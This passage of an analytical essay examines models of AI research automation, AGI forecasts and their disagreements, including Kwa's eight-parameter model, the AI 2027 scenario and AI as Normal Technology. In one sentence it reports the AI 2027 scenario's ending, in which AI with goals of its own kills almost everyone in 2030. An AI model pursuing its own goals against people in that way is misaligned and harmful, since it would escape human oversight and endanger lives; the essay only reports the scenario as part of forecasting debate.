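Automation contributes little of that. With middling values, α is about 0.21, so raising f from zero to 99% multiplies research speed by 100^0.21, or about 2.6. Growth in computing power matters more. The model also never produces a runaway loop if chips and staff are fixed, even at 99% automation. Near full automation, each doubling of S multiplies research speed by at most 2^0.23 within Kwa's ranges, while the growing difficulty of new ideas divides it by at least 2^0.3. AI research can therefore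 reach 99% automation in this model without a runaway loop.

The date depends most on β and v. The effect of v is clear in a simplified version where f is one-third in January 2026 and C × S grows 13-fold every year.

| 1/v | Growth in C × S that takes f from 50% to 73% | Date of 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5 times | Early 2029 |
| 2.5 | 12 times | Early 2031 |
| 4.2 | 67 times | Second half of 2034 |

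Kwa's full simulations tend to give later dates because growth in computing power slows after 2029. Even a β of 0.9 delays the median date only to 2034, so a date after 2036 requires both a high β and slow automation. Labour's share of the returns hardly changes the date, since labour and computing power both grow quickly.

Kwa wrote the model in about 15 hours and calls the parameter values educated guesses. He assumed that AI never automates everything, that automated tasks can't make up for the remaining ones, and that AI doesn't speed up progress through superhuman research taste. These assumptions delay automation or limit its effect. He also couldn't test the model on earlier years, because AI had automated too little research by then. The model has since passed one weak check. With 1/v at 2.5, the starting range implies an uplift of about 1.6 to 2.7 by mid-2026, and Kwa later estimated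 Anthropic's uplift at 2.5.

He built it as a simpler alternative to the model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which treats research taste separately and has 33 parameters, while his has eight. He says that changing one of the 33, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. So a more detailed model can be less informative if nobody can measure its most important input.

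Kwa also assumes that AI labour is never scarce, so running more copies of the same AI makes no difference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology, which lets a company run more AI researchers on each chip and lets AI take over tasks that only humans could do before. In its model, extra copies have a limited effect as long as some tasks need people, and lasting acceleration depends on shrinking the share of tasks that do. But the model leaves out limits on computing power for experiments and training, so it can't settle the dispute between Davidson and his critics.

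### Data that would narrow the range

To measure p, a company could give randomly chosen research teams different amounts of labour and computing power, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Using AI labour would cost less than hiring people. Asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both would be cheaper still. Their answers would help to estimate a but would be of little use for estimating p, because doubling labour multiplies research speed by between 1.33 and 1.46 for every p from −1 to 0.5. To estimate p, teams would need at least ten times the labour, which only AI could realistically supply.

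Estimating r requires knowing how fast software efficiency and each input to research are growing. Estimates of software progress range from threefold to tenfold a year, and a major reason is that companies keep their training compute secret. To estimate v, Kwa suggests repeating uplift studies as models improve, or giving older models the tasks that people now delegate to newer ones.

The effect of AI capability on research is the hardest part to measure. Knowing the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers would help a lot, but companies have not published it. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, the research gain per index point equals this share multiplied by a factor for the value of better AI relative to more AI. Studies from several years ago imply a factor between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend at least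 half of its research budget on running AI if the factor is 0.3, and all of it if the factor is 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the current share. OpenAI has reported only that the part of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, without giving the starting level.

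## Forecasts of AGI and why forecasters disagree

Published forecasts for AGI range from early 2027 to the next century. Some of this range is because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and much of the rest is because they are answering different questions. Few forecasters use a formal model, and those who do still have to guess its most important inputs, as Kwa did for his forecast of 2032.

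### The newest forecasts

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has nearly 2,000 forecasts on its AGI question. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the question's definition of AGI as both too strict and too loose. The definition requires general robotic ability, so an AI that could do every desk job wouldn't count. But it doesn't require AI to work independently for long periods or to have new scientific insights.

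The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower event, the "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave their median dates, by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Their colleague Brendan Halstead added his forecast when the project updated its model in August. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) forecasts the full automation of AI research.

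Anthropic has made the boldest official forecast of the AI companies. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, whose author was sceptical of the forecast.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AGI, including robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
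| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | 50% by mid-2030 |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Wiblin | July 2026 | Fully automated AI research | "Imaginable" in 2027, "plausible" in 2028 |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 |

Only the Metaculus question uses the term AGI. Lifland's forecast of 2030 for an automated coder may not conflict with the Metaculus users' forecast of 2033 for AGI, because an automated coder could arrive years before AGI.

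Anthropic's forecast of AI that at least matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines is almost due. The company's models have come much closer to that level in mathematics than in running a project for months. METR found in October that AI at Anthropic still couldn't do the most important parts of model training by itself.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has given a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028. The term could mean anything from AI that speeds up its human developers, which has arguably arrived, to AI that does research without people. OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, but gave no probability of meeting it. A company may set such a target partly to motivate its staff.

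### One survey, 69 years apart

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' forecasts varied greatly with the wording of the question. Their median date was 2047 for machines that could do all tasks and 2116 for machines that could do all occupations. Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026) uses this gap to argue that most debates about AGI dates are really about definitions.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Yet the researchers put the automation of every occupation 69 years after the automation of every task, a gap that can't reflect a considered belief about AI. Perhaps "tasks" made them think of things computers already do, such as translating a page, while "occupations" made them think of surgeons and plumbers.

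Both dates are also three years old, from before AI agents were very useful. But if changing a question's wording can move the answer by 69 years, we can learn almost nothing about whether two forecasters disagree from a five-year difference between their answers to different questions.

### A date from three guesses

The AI Futures Project's simplest method starts from coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. It assumes that the gain, which is uplift minus 1, keeps doubling at a steady rate until it is large enough for an automated coder:

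months left = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1)/(current uplift − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. With these guesses, the gain (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table varies one guess at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's guesses | Automated coder arrives |
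|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 1.04, roughly his lower bound | Spring 2030 |
| Current uplift is 4, as in Anthropic's poll | September 2027 |
| The gain doubles every 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| The gain doubles every 10 months | Early 2030 |
| Required uplift is 32 | September 2028 |

Someone who thinks AI barely helps programmers and someone who believes Anthropic's poll would make forecasts only about two and a half years apart here, even though people argue a great deal about current uplift. The doubling time matters nearly as much and has had less attention. The 3.6-month figure comes from two Anthropic surveys seven months apart, with reported uplifts of 1.25 and 4. The 1.25 is a median for 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the 4 is a geometric mean, so the change in method could account for part of the growth.

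The trend could also break. Halstead suggests that AI's honesty and judgment may improve more slowly than its technical skill. Engineers would then have to keep checking work that AI could already do, and uplift would grow more slowly.

The group's full model can also use METR's time horizon or AI companies' revenue to estimate when coding will be automated. All three methods give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people guessed the inputs for each method, and all three methods feed into one model of how fast AI improves. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

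These forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible. A law or an agreement between companies to slow down could delay AGI past every forecast date, even if the model was otherwise right.

### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

The best-documented disagreement about AGI is between two works published in April 2025. One is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, which Lifland retells in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. In the scenario, software progress at an imaginary company is 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 as it would be without AI. The company comes close to automating all of its coding in early 2027, and AI then takes over the rest of the research. Within about a year, AI is superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In the ending that its authors considered more likely, AI with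 goals of its own kills almost everyone in 2030.

The date in the title of AI 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when he and his coauthors began writing in 2024, though it was never quite their central forecast. His median had moved later by the time they published, but shifting the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. They still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. A forecaster can believe that and also expect AGI later, because the remaining probability may be spread thinly over many later years.

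In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Kapoor also worked on the CRUX trials, in which agents did the engineering for two research papers well but the research badly.

In November 2025, writers from both sides published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI would be a more or less normal technology until strong AGI arrives, because automating one part of research would leave another part as the bottleneck. They also agreed that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all.

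Forecasters disagree first about what the endpoint is. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI depends on a system's environment as well as the system itself. In their view, a laboratory couldn't build it just by making models bigger, because the AI would have to learn from feedback in the real world, which takes time. *AI 2027* argues that today's models are already on the way to strong AGI, and predicts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI fully automates AI research.

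This also explains why the two sides interpret the same test results differently. They agreed that AI might soon beat experts on nearly every existing benchmark. Narayanan and Kapoor think a perfect score at fixing software bugs would not mean that AI could replace a software engineer, and they expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between benchmarks and real work but treats it as smaller. It uses some tests, including RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating research.

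Even very capable AI might change the economy slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt it gradually, because companies have to reorganise their work around it and find out where it fails. Someone could accept this and still expect AI research to be automated quickly, since AI companies can change how they work without waiting for anybody else.

Some of the predictions both sides agreed on are already out of date. Both thought AI might master even ARC-AGI-3 by 2027 or 2028, and GPT-6 Astra did so in September 2026. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That expectation now looks wrong if mathematics counts as science, because AI solved mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026. People chose those problems, however, so whether AI made the discoveries independently is debatable.

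### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor say their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. They would also consider their view to have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. Both tests come late, and if AI ever does improve itself without human help, it will already be obvious that research automation matters. The first test also needs a definition of "recursive self-improvement", because the head of Google DeepMind already uses the term for the help his researchers get from AI today.

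*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) tracks earlier signs: studies of uplift, AI companies' revenues and valuations, the time horizon for coding, and other benchmarks. If these fall well behind the *AI 2027* scenario, AI Futures Project moves its forecast dates later. But all of these measures could keep rising for years even if AI remained a normal technology, so good results would be only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

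### How AI 2027 has scored so far

The authors compared their scenario with what had happened by early 2026, mainly by measuring the pace of progress. If a change that the scenario expected to take six months took twelve, the pace for that prediction would be 50%.

They put the overall pace at roughly 65%, though the result depends on how they combine the predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, so they averaged within each category first. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The time horizon prediction alone scores 66% against the curve they originally published, which contained an error, and 104% against what their model actually predicted.

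By the AI Futures Project's August update, the overall figure had risen to between 70% and 90%. Some predictions had clearly failed. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the forecasters had been most wrong about how important the public would consider AI.

Research uplift had the lowest score in the first review, at 17%. The blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, since the story depends on AI speeding up its own development. It said the overall score of 65% mainly reflected things such as benchmarks and data centres, which are less directly related to what AI can do in the real world.

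Kokotajlo and Lifland objected in the comments. They had since concluded that uplift was lower in April 2025 than they had believed when they wrote the scenario. Kokotajlo said uplift had grown at about the rate they expected, but from a lower starting point.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the scenario starts with an uplift of 1.20 and adds 0.03 a month, while real uplift starts at 1.00 and adds 0.025. After ten months, real uplift is 1.25, a level the scenario reached in less than two months. The pace is therefore 17%, even though uplift grew 83% as fast as predicted. The objection is fair, but the original forecast was still wrong about how much AI was already helping, and a loop that starts from a lower level takes longer to become powerful.

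METR's assessment of Anthropic allows a rough update. A 1.9-fold acceleration, with 80% of the increase due to AI, implies that AI has made overall progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Greenblatt assumes that a third of normal progress comes from larger training runs, which AI doesn't speed up. On that assumption, AI has made the rest, software progress, about 1.9 times as fast.

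*AI 2027* predicted the same figure, 1.9, for the end of 2026. The close match is partly luck. METR said that a total acceleration of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it, which would give 1.3 or 2.7 by the same calculation. Still, the prediction that looked worst in February may turn out to be one of the better ones.

### Other forecasters' records

Forecasters without a scenario to defend have also made large errors, often by expecting too little. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier study in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) underestimated progress on three benchmarks. In the 2025 survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, respondents predicted a top score of 88% by the end of the year on a test of fixing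 software bugs, but the best model reached 81%. But they underestimated the AI companies' revenue, predicting only about half the actual amount.

A more striking miss appears in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. AI has since solved two of them, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. Spread evenly over the 15 years, the 60% forecast implies about a 4% chance of even one solution in the first year.

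An early success doesn't prove that a forecast of 60% by 2040 was unreasonable, and mathematics may be where AI has surprised people most. But Murphy and colleagues found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about. The panel was much too slow on this question, though many people treat it as the sober alternative to company leaders, who have commercial reasons to exaggerate.

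*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Of the essay's eight major predictions, three were on track, two were open, two were too early to judge, and one, that freely downloadable models would fade, was clearly wrong. These grades are weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2027, because a forecaster can be right about many of the steps before AGI and still be wrong about AGI itself.

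### Whether indicators can separate the two views in advance

The joint essay grew out of the Georgetown workshop, where Kapoor, Larsen and another participant spent two days looking for a near-term prediction on which the two sides strongly disagreed, but didn't find one.

Toner and colleagues describe a similar problem among the participants as a group. Those with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to superintelligence or slower progress that levels off below human performance in some important areas. Both groups could explain away contrary evidence. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, those who expected a plateau saw a lack of general intelligence, while those who expected rapid progress saw poor software that someone would soon fix. When AI automated more research tasks, the second group saw a feedback loop speeding up, while the first thought AI was finishing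 the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, after which progress would stall.

The workshop report describes four ways in which automation could develop.

| Model | As AI does more of the research | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each improvement speeds up the next | People become unnecessary, and AI far surpasses them |
| Fizzle | Automation spreads, but each round yields too little to drive the next | Capabilities level off fairly early |
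| Amdahl's law | Some activities stay beyond AI | People limit the pace |
| Expanding pie | Research keeps needing new kinds of human work | Progress may be very fast, with people still central |

A doubled pace at Anthropic is compatible with all four. By Amdahl's law, it rules out a bottleneck that takes up more than half of the original work. A fivefold acceleration would rule out one that takes up more than a fifth, but a sceptic could then point to one that takes up a tenth. Evidence of this kind can show that any limit on acceleration is higher than a sceptic had claimed, but it can't show that there is no limit.

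A few indicators might distinguish better between these views. If researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do, that would favour the expanding pie. Toner and colleagues also suggest ranking research tasks in the order engineering, running experiments, having ideas and setting strategy, then timing how long AI takes to get from each to the next. But AI might master strategy only shortly before full automation, which would leave little time to act on the result.

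Workshop participants also distinguished between automating AI research and changing the rest of the world. An AI that learns a new job from a few examples could spread quickly from research to medicine or manufacturing. If it needs large amounts of data or many slow experiments for every new field, governments would have time to respond. Measuring how many examples models need as research becomes more automated would help settle the dispute over how quickly AI would spread to other fields, which measures of uplift and the time horizon don't address.

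Lifland is more hopeful than the workshop participants were about getting useful evidence before strong AGI arrives. In his comments on Second Thoughts, he worries more that people won't change their minds, because the evidence will need careful interpretation and there may be no single decisive result.

### Why timelines moved in 2026

Many forecasters pushed their dates back during 2025. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. Greenblatt cut his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The Metaculus median also moved two years later in the year to February 2026, though it remained far earlier than in 2020, when it was about 50 years away.

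Then coding agents became much more useful. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, and two months later described a "magnitude-9 earthquake" in his profession. Wiblin attributes the change to Claude Opus 4.5, which could finish substantial projects without constant help. He points out that nobody had solved the problems that were supposed to be holding agents back, such as the inability to keep learning. More data and computing power had made each step reliable enough for long tasks to succeed.

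Revenue and chip rental prices provided evidence that didn't depend on benchmarks. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May, after growing for five and a half months at a rate that would multiply it 85-fold in a year. The price of renting a four-year-old type of AI chip rose by half from December, although such prices normally fall. Customers evidently valued what they were getting, but that may have been help with ordinary software, which is little evidence of whether AI can choose a good research direction.

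In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier. One reason was that METR's time horizon was growing faster, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lowering that requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate. So perhaps a third of his shift came from a new opinion about how good AI has to be, and that opinion is much harder to check than AI's rate of improvement.

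Wiblin's forecast dates for AGI moved about a year earlier, and he thought this was typical of the people he follows. His main reason for caution was that AI still handles messy work poorly. An AI system running a café in Stockholm arranged an electricity supplier and hired two baristas, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. On a new test that imitates a month of office work, the best model fully completed only about 3% of tasks.

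He also names four uncertainties that keep later dates possible: how many different skills research automation needs, whether today's models lack some crucial ability, how far training on checkable tasks improves performance on other work, and whether a shortage of computing power would limit fully automated research. He moved his forecast by only one year despite a year of dramatic news because none of these uncertainties concerns what happened in 2026.

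The wider panel's forecasts moved in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups, surveyed between 20 April and 11 May, expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier.

All of these forecasts predate some of the most important evidence. As of late November, the AI Futures Project had last updated its timelines in August, before GPT-6 Astra was released, the Riemann hypothesis was proved and METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. In July, Wiblin was a little surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics. He also thought Anthropic's progress had returned to its old rate after one large jump, and said renewed acceleration would be a big deal. The mathematical proofs should change his view less than METR's finding, because he had already decided to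 assume that AI would become superhuman at mathematics and to watch messy work instead.

### Whether forecasters are converging

Kokotajlo and Lifland work in the same group, discuss the same data and use the same model, so comparing their forecasts is a good test of whether shared evidence leads forecasters to agree.

| | Start of 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
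| Lifland's median | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| Gap | About 2¼ years | About 2 years |
| Lifland's expected wait divided by Kokotajlo's | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The gap between their forecast dates shrank slightly, but that isn't much evidence of convergence. If one person always expects progress to take twice as long as the other does, the gap will shrink as the event approaches even if neither changes their mind. The ratio of their expected waiting times is a better measure, and it grew. They reacted to the same news in the same way and still disagreed.

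In an earlier post from the AI Futures Project, Lifland attributes much of his disagreement with Kokotajlo over coding to "vibes". Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents will lead to full automation in 2027 or 2028, and Lifland feels that it will take longer. New results on the same trend may not change either feeling. An individual's view can also be unstable. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, but decided after more careful thought that he was close to Lifland.

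In the panel that Murphy and colleagues studied, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all adopted the average view.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have come slightly closer on how quickly AI improves at research taste. In their model, the number for this rate has the greatest influence on how soon superintelligence follows an automated coder. Kokotajlo used 3.0 and Lifland 2.1, and changing only this number in Kokotajlo's version lengthens the interval from 1 year to 1.75 years. In August, early results from a new test of research taste led Lifland to raise his number to 2.3, while Kokotajlo kept his at 3.0. The test measured the quantity they disagreed about, which another point on the time-horizon chart would not have done.
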